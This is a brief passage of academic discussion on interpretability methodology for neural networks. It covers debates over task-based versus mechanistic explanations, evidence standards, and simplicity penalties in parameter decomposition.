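Some researchers hold that interpretability should aim at useful results on well-chosen tasks, not at a true account of the network's internals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task generalizes only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. But they accept that some uses need less precision than others. Classifying texts may require only that the codes preserve the information up to a linear mixture, whereas editing a single fact requires a separate code for it.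 Lin and Liu consider the objection that their rule would produce boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict. McCormick accepts that science often proceeds on partial evidence, and asks only that authors label it as partial.

McCormick argues that preferring the simplest explanation is itself an assumption, which authors should state and test. This is a reply to the last objection, that simplicity will pick out the right mechanism. The reply applies to parameter decomposition, because its complexity penalties help determine how many parts it finds. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and no reason to think their penalties are the best ones.
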